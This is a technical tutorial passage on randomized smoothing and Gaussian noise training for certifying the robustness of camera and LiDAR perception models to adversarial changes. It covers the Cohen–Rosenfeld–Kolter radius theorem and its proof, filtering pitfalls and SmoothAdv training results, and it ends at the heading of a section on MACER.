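# Gaussian Noise Training and Randomized Smoothing for Certifying Camera and LiDAR Perception Models

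## What is being certified, and for which inputs

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a machine-learning model's answer. It adds Gaussian noise (independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero) to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and combines the answers, for instance by majority vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a theorem gives a certified radius, and no change to the original input within that distance can alter the combined answer. The theorem does not depend on the model's internal structure, so engineers can apply the method to the large neural networks that cars and robots use for perception. These networks may classify camera images, process 3D scans from LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), or draw boxes around vehicles and pedestrians.

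Provable protection of this kind is called a certified defence. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes randomized smoothing as the most popular such technique. A network trained only on clean images tends to do badly on noisy ones, so developers usually train it on noisy data before smoothing it.

### Adversarial perturbations

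Image classifiers that are highly accurate on ordinary test pictures can fail on nearly identical pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that the model returns a different answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example for a model f and an input x as an input x′ for which d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x′), where d is a measure of distance and ε is a small number.

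In one well-known case, noise too faint for a person to notice makes a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. In another, stickers on a stop sign cause networks to misclassify it, though no human driver would find them confusing. The noise changes the whole picture slightly, while the stickers change a few patches a great deal, so whether a change counts as small depends on the choice of distance measure d.

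A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only observe its outputs. Anderson and colleagues note that the black-box case is more realistic, but keeping the model secret offers weak protection because an altered image that misleads one network often misleads others trained on the same data. A certificate applies to both kinds of attack because it covers every change up to a given size, however the attacker finds it.

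### Empirical and certified robustness

Early defences had a poor record. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers proposed model distillation (training one network on the outputs of another) as a robust defence, which others then broke. Another group argued that adversarial examples would seldom matter in the physical world because even slight camera movements rotate and rescale the image, but a later attack still worked after rotation and rescaling.

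These defences are empirical, meaning that the evidence for them is that known attacks fail. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) named adversarial training as the most successful of them at the time. Developers who use it search for adversarial examples during training and add them to the training set. But for any single prediction of such a model, they can usually conclude at most that a particular attack found no harmful change, and a stronger attack might find one.

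A certified defence comes with a proof that the model's answer is constant throughout some set of inputs around x. Exact certification methods determine whether a harmful change of a given size exists, but in 2019 they worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods either prove that no harmful change exists or reach no conclusion, which can happen even when the model is robust. Randomized smoothing is conservative. Its certificates also rely on random sampling, so each has a small failure probability α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001 in most of their experiments.

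A certificate guarantees that a model's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. A model that consistently classified stop signs as yield signs under noise would have large certified radii. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. They compute it on a test set because, as Lecuyer and colleagues observe, the field has no settled definition of every plausible input to a model.

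### Measuring a change with the ℓ2 norm

The proofs for Gaussian noise measure changes by the ℓ2 norm. For a change δ with coordinates δ₁ to δ_d, it is ordinary straight-line distance in d dimensions:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}$$

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the size of an ℓ2 change on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 can alter one pixel by the full 255 grey levels, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. "Pixel" here means one colour value of one pixel, since changing red, green and blue together by 255 gives an ℓ2 change of √3, or about 1.73.

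A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. An ℓ2 change of 1.0 spread evenly over all of them shifts each by about two thirds of a grey level, which nobody would see. The stop-sign stickers change the image far more. Changing every colour value in a 50 × 50 pixel patch by half the scale gives an ℓ2 change of about 43, far beyond the radii in this report.

Other norms suit other attacks. The ℓ0 norm is the number of coordinates that change, regardless of how much, which suits sticker attacks. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. A small limit in one norm can allow a large change in another. If an attacker may move every value of a 224 × 224 image by up to 8 grey levels, the ℓ2 norm of the change can reach about 12, so an ℓ2 certificate of 1.0 does not cover that attacker.

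### The base model and the smoothed model

Smoothing involves two models. The base model f is the trained network. The smoothed model g returns the class that f is most likely to return when the input carries Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose the base model classifies 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph of a stop sign and returns "stop sign" for 820 of them, "yield sign" for 130 and "speed limit" for 50. The smoothed model's answer is "stop sign", and 0.82 is an estimate of the top-class probability p_A, the chance that the base model returns its most common class under noise. We have to estimate p_A because the definition of g uses exact probabilities, which nobody can compute for a neural network. The base model's answer for the clean photograph does not count towards this result, so the two models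 can give different answers for the same photograph.

If an attacker alters the photograph slightly, its noisy copies all shift by the same small amount. The smaller this shift is relative to σ, the more the old and new distributions of copies overlap. The base model gives a noisy image the same label whichever photograph it came from, so this overlap limits how much the vote can change. To change the answer, the attacker has to lower the "stop sign" share from 82% until another class overtakes it. The theorem in the next section converts the margin between the two classes into a radius.

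The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a 224 × 224 colour image has an ℓ2 norm of roughly 97, while the radii that Cohen and colleagues certify at that noise level stay below 1. The base model's accuracy on noisy images therefore matters a great deal.

The noise level σ is a standard deviation. Each coordinate receives its own draw, and about two thirds of the draws lie between −σ and +σ. On a 0–1 pixel scale, σ = 0.25 means a typical disturbance of about 64 grey levels. The wording in papers is often careless. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a framework for certifying detectors that combine camera and LiDAR, describes models trained with "noise variance σ=0.25 and σ=0.5". But it defines the noise as N(0, σ²I), so these values are standard deviations, and the variances are 0.0625 and 0.25. Since the certified radius grows in proportion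 to σ, a reader who took 0.25 as the variance would infer σ = 0.5 and overestimate the radius by a factor of two.

### Images and point clouds

A smoothing procedure treats an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The meaning of a radius depends on the length of that list. Huang and colleagues use images of 64 × 87 pixels. With three colour channels, that is 16,704 values, and an ℓ2 change of 1.0, spread evenly, moves each value by about two grey levels, three times as much as on a 224 × 224 image.

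The meaning of a certified radius also depends on whether noise is added before or after the image is standardized. Many pipelines standardize an image by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues add the noise first, so their radii refer to original pixel values. If a pipeline standardizes first, a radius of 1.0 corresponds to only about 0.225 on the original scale.

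A point cloud of N points has 3N coordinates, and noise can be added to each of them. LiDAR coordinates are in metres, so moving one point by a metre and moving 10,000 points by a centimetre each are both ℓ2 changes of 1.0. Datasets of single objects, such as chairs, usually rescale every shape to a common size, often to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. Noise with σ = 0.25 therefore typically moves each coordinate by about 25 centimetres in a street scan, but by about an eighth of the sphere's diameter in a rescaled chair.

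For LiDAR, additive noise moves existing points without creating or deleting any, so the resulting ℓ2 certificate covers only displaced points and does not cover an attacker who inserts false laser returns. Changes with an obvious physical meaning can also be very large in the ℓ2 norm. If a car accounts for 500 points and drives one metre forward, the norm of the change is about 22. Huang and colleagues call such changes semantic transformations, and certifying them requires additional machinery.

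### What a 3D detector returns

A classifier returns one label per input. A 3D object detector returns a list of variable length, with one entry for each object that it finds. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, who study fusion detectors (which take a camera image and a LiDAR point cloud together), each entry has three parts:

- a box given by seven numbers: the three coordinates of its centre, its width, height and length, and its angle of rotation in the ground plane;
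- a class label, such as "car" or "pedestrian";
- a confidence score between 0 and 1.

An attacker has more to aim at here than with a classifier. Lowering the confidence below the threshold at which the system reports a vehicle, usually 0.8 in their work, makes the car disappear from the output. Leaving the confidence alone and displacing the box puts the car in the wrong place. The standard measure of box quality is intersection over union, or IoU, which for two boxes B₁ and B₂ is

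$$\mathrm{IoU}(B_1,B_2)=\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(B_1\cap B_2)}{\mathrm{Vol}(B_1\cup B_2)}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Suppose a car's true box is 4 metres long, and the predicted box is the right size but 1 metre too far forward. The boxes share 3 metres of length and together cover 5, so the IoU is 0.6. At an error of about 1.33 metres, the IoU drops to 0.5, a common threshold for counting a detection as correct.

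Certifying a detector means proving a lower bound on a number. Huang and colleagues seek to show either that the confidence stays above a threshold for every permitted change, or that the IoU with the true box does. Majority voting does not suit continuous outputs like these, so smoothing for detectors uses the median over noisy copies instead.

### From PixelDP to a tight bound

Other researchers had already tried classifying noisy copies as a heuristic when Lecuyer and colleagues proved a guarantee for the method in 2018 and called it PixelDP. They adapted the guarantee from differential privacy, a framework for randomizing computations on a database so that changing one record can alter the distribution of results only by a bounded amount, by treating the image as the database and its pixels as the records. This gave the first certified results on ImageNet: 60% certified accuracy for ℓ2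 changes up to 0.1, with ordinary accuracy reduced by 8.5 percentage points. Later that year Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a larger radius for the same procedure using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Both bounds were loose, because the smoothed model was always robust to larger changes than they guaranteed. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues dropped the privacy analysis, gave the method its present name and proved a tight bound, meaning that no larger radius follows from the class probabilities alone. With σ = 1, and a base model that assigns 90% of noisy copies to the leading class and 10% to the runner-up, the PixelDP formula yields a radius of about 0.39, the formula of Li and colleagues about 1.03, and the tight bound about 1.28.

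## The guarantee of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter

Cohen and colleagues proved the formula that converts the smoothed model's vote into a certified radius. The formula uses the noise level σ, the top-class probability p_A, and the probability p_B of the runner-up, which is the class the base model returns second most often under noise.

### Theorem 1

The formula uses the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from this distribution falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the value that a draw falls below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 because half of all draws are negative. The values of Φ⁻¹ at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.99 are about −1.28, 1.28 and 2.33. In the formula, Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the vote into a distance, measured in standard deviations.

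Let f be any base model and g its smoothed model. Suppose that under noise f returns class c_A with probability p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_B is smaller than p_A. Theorem 1 guarantees that g(x + δ) = c_A for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The guarantee still holds if p_A is only a lower bound on the true probability and p_B only an upper bound. Engineers rely on this because they have to estimate both probabilities by sampling.

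Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base model returns "stop sign" for 90% of noisy copies, "yield sign" for 6% and various other classes for the remaining 4%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.90) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.06) ≈ −1.55, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.84 ≈ 0.71. If we know p_A but not p_B, we have to allow for the possibility that one class receives the whole remaining 10%. Because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula then simplifies to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

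and the radius drops to about 0.64. Cohen and colleagues use this shorter formula in their certification procedure. They observed that the leftover votes usually go to a single runner-up, in which case it costs little.

At a fixed p_A the radius grows in proportion to σ, but heavier noise usually lowers p_A because it makes images harder to classify. In the example, doubling the noise level to σ = 1 increases the shorter formula's radius only if the base model still returns "stop sign" for more than about 74% of noisy copies. At σ = 0.5, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 1.16 to 1.55. The radius becomes infinite only at p_A = 1, which requires the base model to return c_A practically everywhere, because Gaussian noise can reach any point of the input space.

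The theorem does not involve the true label, so it can certify a wrong answer as well as a right one. It also does not make the base model f robust. Even where g has a large certified radius, a tiny change to x may change the answer f gives. A car that ran f once on each camera frame would therefore gain nothing from the certificate. It would have to take the vote on every frame, and each frame would have its own radius.

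### Proof for two classes

Suppose c_A and c_B are the only classes, and fix a change δ. The noisy copies of the original input follow the distribution X = N(x, σ²I), and those of the altered input follow Y = N(x + δ, σ²I). The base model returns c_A on some region of the input space. We know only that this region contains at least p_A of the probability of X, and we need to show that it also contains more than half of the probability of Y.

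The region may have any shape, so the proof looks for the worst one: among all regions with probability p_A under X, which has the least under Y? To find it, compare the two probability densities μ_X and μ_Y at a point z:

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)} = \exp\left(\frac{\delta^{T}(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This ratio depends on z only through δᵀ(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The ratio is therefore constant on any flat surface perpendicular to δ, and it grows as that surface moves in the direction of δ.

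The worst region must have probability p_A under X and as little probability as possible under Y. The ratio at each point is the amount of Y-probability added per unit of X-probability, so we add the points with the lowest ratio first and stop when the region's probability under X reaches p_A. The resulting region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, here perpendicular to δ.

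Any other region with the same X-probability as the half-space has at least as much Y-probability. It must leave out part of the half-space and replace it with an equal amount of X-probability from beyond the boundary, where the ratio is always higher, so the exchange can only add Y-probability. This argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

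The worst base model is thus a linear classifier, and what remains is to locate its boundary. Only the part of the noise along δ can carry a copy across the boundary, and that part is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. For the half-space to contain p_A of the probability of X, its boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ. The altered input x + δ is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖₂. The worst-case model therefore returns c_A on noisy copies of the altered input with probability

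$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above one half exactly when the expression in the large brackets is positive, that is, when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). That completes the proof.

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, the boundary is 0.64 away from x, and the worst-case vote changes as follows.

| ℓ2 size of the change | Lowest possible share for the leading class |
|---|---|
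| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 68% |
| 0.6 | 53% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

### More than two classes

With more classes, the leading class can win with less than half of the vote, so the proof also needs a limit on how far a rival can rise. Cohen and colleagues apply the same argument to a rival class c_B with probability p_B. The region with probability p_B under X that gains the most under Y is again a half-space, this time at the far end in the direction of δ. After the change, the share of c_A is at least the value on the left, and the share of c_B is at most the value on the right:

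$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) \qquad\qquad \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The two values are equal when ‖δ‖₂ equals the R of Theorem 1. The formula has a factor of one half because the same change can lower one share and raise the other.

In the stop-sign example, they meet at a distance of 0.71, where "stop sign" and "yield sign" each have about 45% of the vote and the other classes share the rest. The shorter formula gives 0.64, the distance at which the vote for "stop sign" could fall to 50%.

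### Tightness

Theorem 2 shows that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone. If p_A + p_B ≤ 1, then for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ > R, some base model has exactly these class probabilities at x, but its smoothed model does not return c_A at x + δ. The proof of Theorem 1 constructs this base model, which returns c_A on one half-space, c_B on the opposite one and other classes in between. When ‖δ‖₂ exceeds R in the direction of the c_B half-space, the base model is more likely to return c_B than c_A under the noise.

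The condition on the sum does not restrict the guarantee. If an engineer's upper bound for p_B is so loose that it and p_A add up to more than 1, replacing that bound with 1 − p_A gives a valid and larger radius.

The changes we can certify from p_A and p_B alone therefore form exactly a ball of radius R. No proof that uses only these two probabilities can extend the certificate in any direction, even to changes that look harmless to a person, such as a slight brightening of the whole picture.

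But this limit applies only when we know nothing about the base model beyond its class probabilities, so certifying a larger radius requires more information about the model. Theorem 2 uses a different counterexample for each change δ. The linear classifier that fails for one change is unaffected by changes perpendicular to it, so a real base model need not be fragile in every direction, or in any direction just beyond R.

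### Linear models and neural networks

For a linear base model with two classes, the certificate is exact. Such a model computes wᵀx + b and returns one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Its decision boundary lies at a distance of D = |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖₂ from x. Gaussian noise around x always puts more than half of the copies on the side where x lies, so smoothing does not change any of the model's answers. The share on that side is p_A = Φ(D/σ), and the formula gives

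$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\Phi\left(D/\sigma\right)\right) = D$$

When the decision boundary is flat, the noise level σ cancels out of the certified radius. If the boundary is 0.5 away, p_A is about 0.98 at σ = 0.25 and about 0.69 at σ = 1, but the certified radius is 0.5 in both cases. Any gain from a higher noise level therefore has to come from the curvature of the base model's decision boundaries.

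For nonlinear base models, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a base model that takes a single number and returns class −1 between −t and t and class 1 everywhere else. With σ = 1 and t ≈ 0.61, about 54% of noisy copies of x = 0 land outside the interval, so the smoothed model returns class 1 with a certified radius of only 0.1. Moving x in either direction sends even more copies outside, so the smoothed model returns class 1 for every input. With a suitable t, the certified radius can be arbitrarily small while the true radius remains infinite. The example also shows how much the two models can differ, since the base model returns class −1 at x = 0.

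Neural networks fall somewhere between these cases, and Cohen and colleagues used an attack to find out where. They smoothed an ImageNet model with σ = 0.25 and certified each image with a failure probability of 0.01. For every image that the model classified correctly with a certified radius R, they searched beyond R for a change that would make the model misclassify it. They used a form of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the model's error and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the permitted distance. The attack succeeded for 17% of the images within 1.5R and for 53% within 2R.

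For just over half of the images, the true radius is less than twice the certified one, so the theorem's bound is not extremely loose for this network. The other 47% are weaker evidence, because a failed attack does not prove that an image is safe. Part of the gap between the true and certified radii comes from sampling, since R was computed from a conservative estimate of p_A.

A better attack might have found more harmful changes, so the figures of 17% and 53% are best read as minimums. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) argued that an attack on a smoothed model should try to lower the average probability of the correct class over the noisy copies. Computing an error for each copy and averaging the errors instead amounts to looking for a change that fools the base model despite the noise, and a few copies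 with enormous errors can dominate that average even though each has only one vote. Salman and colleagues found the difference crucial in practice.

### The Lipschitz form

There is a second way to state the guarantee, and it extends to outputs other than class labels. Cohen and colleagues credit it to two papers that appeared after their own work had circulated, one by Levine, Singla and Feizi and the other by Salman and colleagues. Let h be any function that takes an input and returns a number between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be its average over noisy copies of x. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

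$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x)) - \Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x'))\right| \le \frac{\|x-x'\|_2}{\sigma}$$

A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance its input moves. Here the multiple is 1/σ, so more noise makes the averaged function flatter.

To prove Theorem 1, for each class c, let h be 1 where the base model returns c and 0 elsewhere, so that ĥ is the share of the vote for c. A change δ can lower Φ⁻¹ of the leading class's share, and raise Φ⁻¹ of any other class's share, by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ each. No other class can therefore match the leading class while 2‖δ‖₂/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), which gives the same R.

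Salman and colleagues call this a nonlinear Lipschitz property because the limit applies to Φ⁻¹ of the average, not to the average itself. The average also has a maximum slope of about 0.4/σ, but it can be that steep only near a share of 50%. In the two-class example with σ = 0.5, a proof that assumed this slope from 90% down to 50% would certify a radius of only 0.50 instead of 0.64.

The base model does not need to be continuous. Rose and Oprea explain that the averaging creates the continuity, and that the strength of the guarantee depends on how consistent the base model's outputs are around the input. They also describe a third style of proof, based on f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. It helps when the randomization is more complicated than added Gaussian noise. In their setting, for example, the procedure also selects a random subset of the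 training data, and the ratio of densities is usually too complicated for the Neyman–Pearson argument.

The Lipschitz form suits detectors because h can be almost any function, such as the confidence score that a detector assigns to a car. Suppose σ = 0.25 and the average confidence over noisy copies is 0.90. The average stays above a reporting threshold of 0.8 for every change to the input smaller than 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.90) − Φ⁻¹(0.80)), or about 0.11.

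Alternatively, h can be 1 when the detector places the car within 20 metres and 0 when it places the car farther away. The average is then the share of noisy copies with a prediction of 20 metres or less. The inequality limits how much such shares can change and therefore how much the median prediction can change, which median smoothing relies on. The inequality extends to fusion detectors if each sensor's change is divided by that sensor's noise level.

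### Bounded inputs and discarded copies

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but adding Gaussian noise can push them outside this range. At σ = 0.25, about 5% of draws push a mid-grey value out of range, and half make a black value negative. Engineers can leave out-of-range values unchanged, clip them to the nearest limit, or discard them and draw again.

The guarantee still holds if impossible pixel values in the noisy image are left alone, because Theorem 1 applies to base models that take any list of numbers as input. It also holds if they are clipped. Clipping applies the same fixed rule to every noisy image, whatever the original photograph, so we can regard it as the first step of the base model.

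Discarding noisy copies is less simple, and Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, worked out when the guarantee still holds. Suppose a system discards nine out of ten noisy copies and one class wins 90% of the remaining votes. The system might report p_A = 0.9, but the Neyman–Pearson argument applies to the probability that a copy is both kept and given that label, which is only 0.09. An attacker who alters the input can also change the proportion of copies kept, and the ordinary proof does not account for this.

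If the set of retained inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, the ordinary formula remains valid with vote shares computed from the retained inputs alone. The set of images with every pixel value between 0 and 1 is convex, so the formula still holds when noise is redrawn until every pixel value is in that range. The result adds nothing to the radius the formula gives.

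The formula can fail if the retained set is not convex, as with a filter that keeps only the noisy copies on which the base model is confident. Khilji and colleagues give an example with a single input number and σ = 1, in which the filter keeps values below −1, all labelled 0, and values above 1, all labelled 1. At x = −0.1, label 0 has about 58% of the surviving votes, and the formula returns a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at x = 0, only 0.1 away. They also prove that, for any majority short of 100%, the surviving shares and σ alone cannot guarantee any positive radius for every possible filter.

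The correction is to count discarded copies in the total. In the example, 18.4% of all copies survive with label 0 and 13.6% survive with label 1. Theorem 1 then gives a radius of exactly 0.1. The smoothed model's answers stay the same, because dividing every class's votes by the same larger total does not change their order.

Khilji and colleagues found the same error in released software. They tested the image code of AuditVotes, a smoothing method that keeps only confident votes, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. At σ = 0.25, with a filter that kept copies on which the network's confidence exceeded 0.9, the share of test images that were correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 was 60% under the released calculation and 32% under the corrected one. In a separate set of 128 images, chosen without looking at the model's output, they confirmed 12 cases in which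 a change smaller than the reported radius altered the answer.

Filtering did not help even when they certified it properly. Smoothing the same network without discarding any copies certified 39% of the CIFAR-10 images at that radius. They also tested a filter with a simple geometric shape, which let them prove a limit on the spread of the surviving copies and so obtain larger certificates. On 2,000 images from a newer version of the dataset, that method certified 892 at a radius of 0.2, compared with 725 when they counted discarded copies in the total and 948 with no filter.

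## Training the base model on noisy inputs

Theorem 1 holds no matter how developers train the base model, but the smoothed model is useful only if the base model correctly classifies most noisy copies of an input.

### Why clean training is not enough

Most Gaussian noise lands close to its centre in one or two dimensions, but almost none does in many dimensions. The squared ℓ2 norm of the noise is a sum of d independent terms that average σ² each, so the norm is nearly always close to σ√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image at σ = 0.25, the norm is about 97 with a standard deviation of only 0.18, so a noisy copy practically never falls within a distance of 90 of the original.

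Cohen and colleagues conclude that when σ is moderately high, natural images and noisy images occupy virtually separate regions of the input space. Clean training includes no examples from the noisy region, so it does not determine how the network behaves there.

A distance of 97 is large, given that two unrelated ImageNet photographs are roughly 120 apart. But the noise points in a random direction, nearly perpendicular to the line between any two photographs, so a noisy copy is about 97 from its original and about 154 from an unrelated photograph. The correct label is still recoverable in principle, and noise training aims to teach the network to recover it.

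A network that has not learned to classify noisy inputs usually has a low p_A. At σ = 0.25, a base model that returns the correct class for 99% of noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.58. At 60% the radius is 0.06, and below 50% the shorter formula gives no certificate.

A network can also fail by giving almost every noisy image the same label. Its certified radii are then large, but on CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are equally common, its certified accuracy would be only 10% at every radius up to the largest that the number of samples allows.

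### The training loop

Cohen and colleagues followed Lecuyer and colleagues in using Gaussian augmentation. One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images and apply the usual random crops and horizontal flips.
2. For every colour value of every image, draw a new number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add it.
3. Keep the original labels.
4. Run the network on the noisy images, compute the cross-entropy loss and update the weights.

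The cross-entropy loss for one image is −log of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is the usual loss for training classifiers, so adding noise requires only another line or two of code. Cohen and colleagues made standardization the first layer of the network, so that images are standardized after the noise is added. For a point cloud, the same training loop adds noise to the coordinates.

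New noise must be drawn each time an image is used in training, because a large network could memorize the noise if each image had only one fixed noisy version. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) trained for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10, so their networks received 150 different noisy versions of every image.

Generating the noise takes very little compute compared with running the network. Horváth and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 in 1.7 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cohen and colleagues took about three days to train a 50-layer network on ImageNet with four such cards.

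### Why the ordinary loss works

The smoothed model depends on the share of noisy copies that the base model classifies correctly, whereas cross-entropy depends on the probabilities the network assigns to each copy. Cohen and colleagues connect the two in an appendix. Ideally, training would maximize the sum, over training images x_i with labels c_i, of

$$\log \Pr_\varepsilon\left[f(x_i+\varepsilon)=c_i\right]$$

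This quantity has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every predicted class the same. So they replace the yes-or-no outcome for each copy with F_c(x), the probability that the network's final softmax layer assigns to class c. (Softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities.) The objective for one image becomes

$$\log \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[F_{c_i}(x_i+\varepsilon)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\log F_{c_i}(x_i+\varepsilon)\right]$$

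The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality because the logarithm is concave. The right-hand side is the negative of the cross-entropy loss on noisy images, so minimizing that loss raises a lower bound on an approximation of the ideal objective.

This justifies the method only loosely, because both steps can fail. Consider two networks on a two-class problem. Network A assigns the correct class a probability of 0.45 on every noisy copy, so it misclassifies all of them. Network B assigns it 0.99 on 90% of copies and 0.0001 on the rest, so it classifies 90% correctly. But A has the lower average cross-entropy, at 0.80 compared with 0.93 for B. The left-hand side of the inequality correctly ranks B higher, at −0.12 compared with −0.80 for A.

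Cross-entropy also gives little reward for making already consistent predictions more consistent. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified radius by a third but log p_A by only 0.009. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training for certified accuracy at a chosen radius could work better, and later methods use versions of this idea.

### Matching the training noise to the smoothing noise

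In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise level and smoothed it with the same σ. In another test, they held the smoothing noise at σ = 0.50 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy was highest when the two matched. Training with too little noise seemed to lower it more than training with too much.

The noise level may matter so much because it determines how far the noisy copies lie from the original image. Doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.50 doubles this distance, and in practice the two ranges of distances do not overlap. A network trained only at the lower level therefore has no more examples of the heavier noise than one trained on clean images, although what it has learned may partly carry over.

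A plausible reason for the asymmetry is that heavy noise hides fine detail but leaves coarse shapes visible. A network trained with too little noise may rely on texture that the smoothing noise hides. Its predictions would then vary across noisy copies of the same input, so we would expect more abstentions and lower accuracy, even at radius 0. A network trained with too much noise relies on coarse shapes, which remain visible under the lighter smoothing noise. Its predictions should stay fairly consistent, but it doesn't use details that could separate similar classes, such as two types of truck, so more of its certified answers should be wrong.

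A mismatch between the training noise and the test-time noise lowers accuracy but does not invalidate the certificate, because Theorem 1 does not depend on how the base model was trained. The radius formula must use the σ of the noise added at test time. If an engineer trains at σ = 0.50, smooths at σ = 0.25 and puts 0.50 in the formula, every stated radius is twice as large as it should be.

Another option is to draw a new σ for each training batch, for example between 0 and 1, so that one network can handle several noise levels. The loss is an average over those levels, and a network of limited size has to divide its capacity among them. Training separate networks avoids this compromise but requires a full training run for each σ.

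### Adversarial training of the smoothed model

Gaussian augmentation trains on random changes to an image, while an attacker picks the worst one. Salman and colleagues therefore built their attack on smoothed models into noise training, in a method called SmoothAdv. For a training image x with label y, they look for the altered image within a distance ρ that most reduces the average probability of the correct class:

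$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\rho}\; -\log \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[F_y(x'+\varepsilon)\right]$$

The algorithm draws between one and eight noise patterns for each image and estimates the average from those. It then alters the image with several steps of projected gradient descent to lower that average. Finally, it trains the network on the altered image with each of the same noise patterns added, keeping the original label.

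The certificate still comes from smoothing, and adversarial training only makes the base model's predictions on noisy copies of an input agree more often. Salman and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base model without averaging over noise, and certified accuracy was noticeably lower than with attacks that do average over it.

On ImageNet, their best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 56%, compared with 49% for Gaussian augmentation. At radius 2.0, it was 28%, compared with 19%. The table shows the gains on CIFAR-10, including those from adding both extra unlabelled images and pre-training on other images.

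| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 4% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 16% |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | 81% | 63% | 37% | 29% | 16% |

The extra data helps at small radii but makes no difference at 1.0 and above. These figures use the best model for each radius, chosen from many training runs, so no single model achieves a whole row. With one network per method at σ = 0.25, Horváth and colleagues measured a certified accuracy at radius 0.25 of 62.8% for SmoothAdv and 60.0% for Gaussian augmentation, a gap of 2.8 points compared with 12 in the table.

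The main drawback is slow training, because each gradient step of the attack runs the network on several noisy copies of every training image. With ten steps and eight copies, Horváth and colleagues needed 103 hours to train the 110-layer network at σ = 0.25, about 59 times as long as with Gaussian augmentation. At σ = 0.50 they used two steps and two copies, and training took 27.5 hours.

### MACER and consistency training

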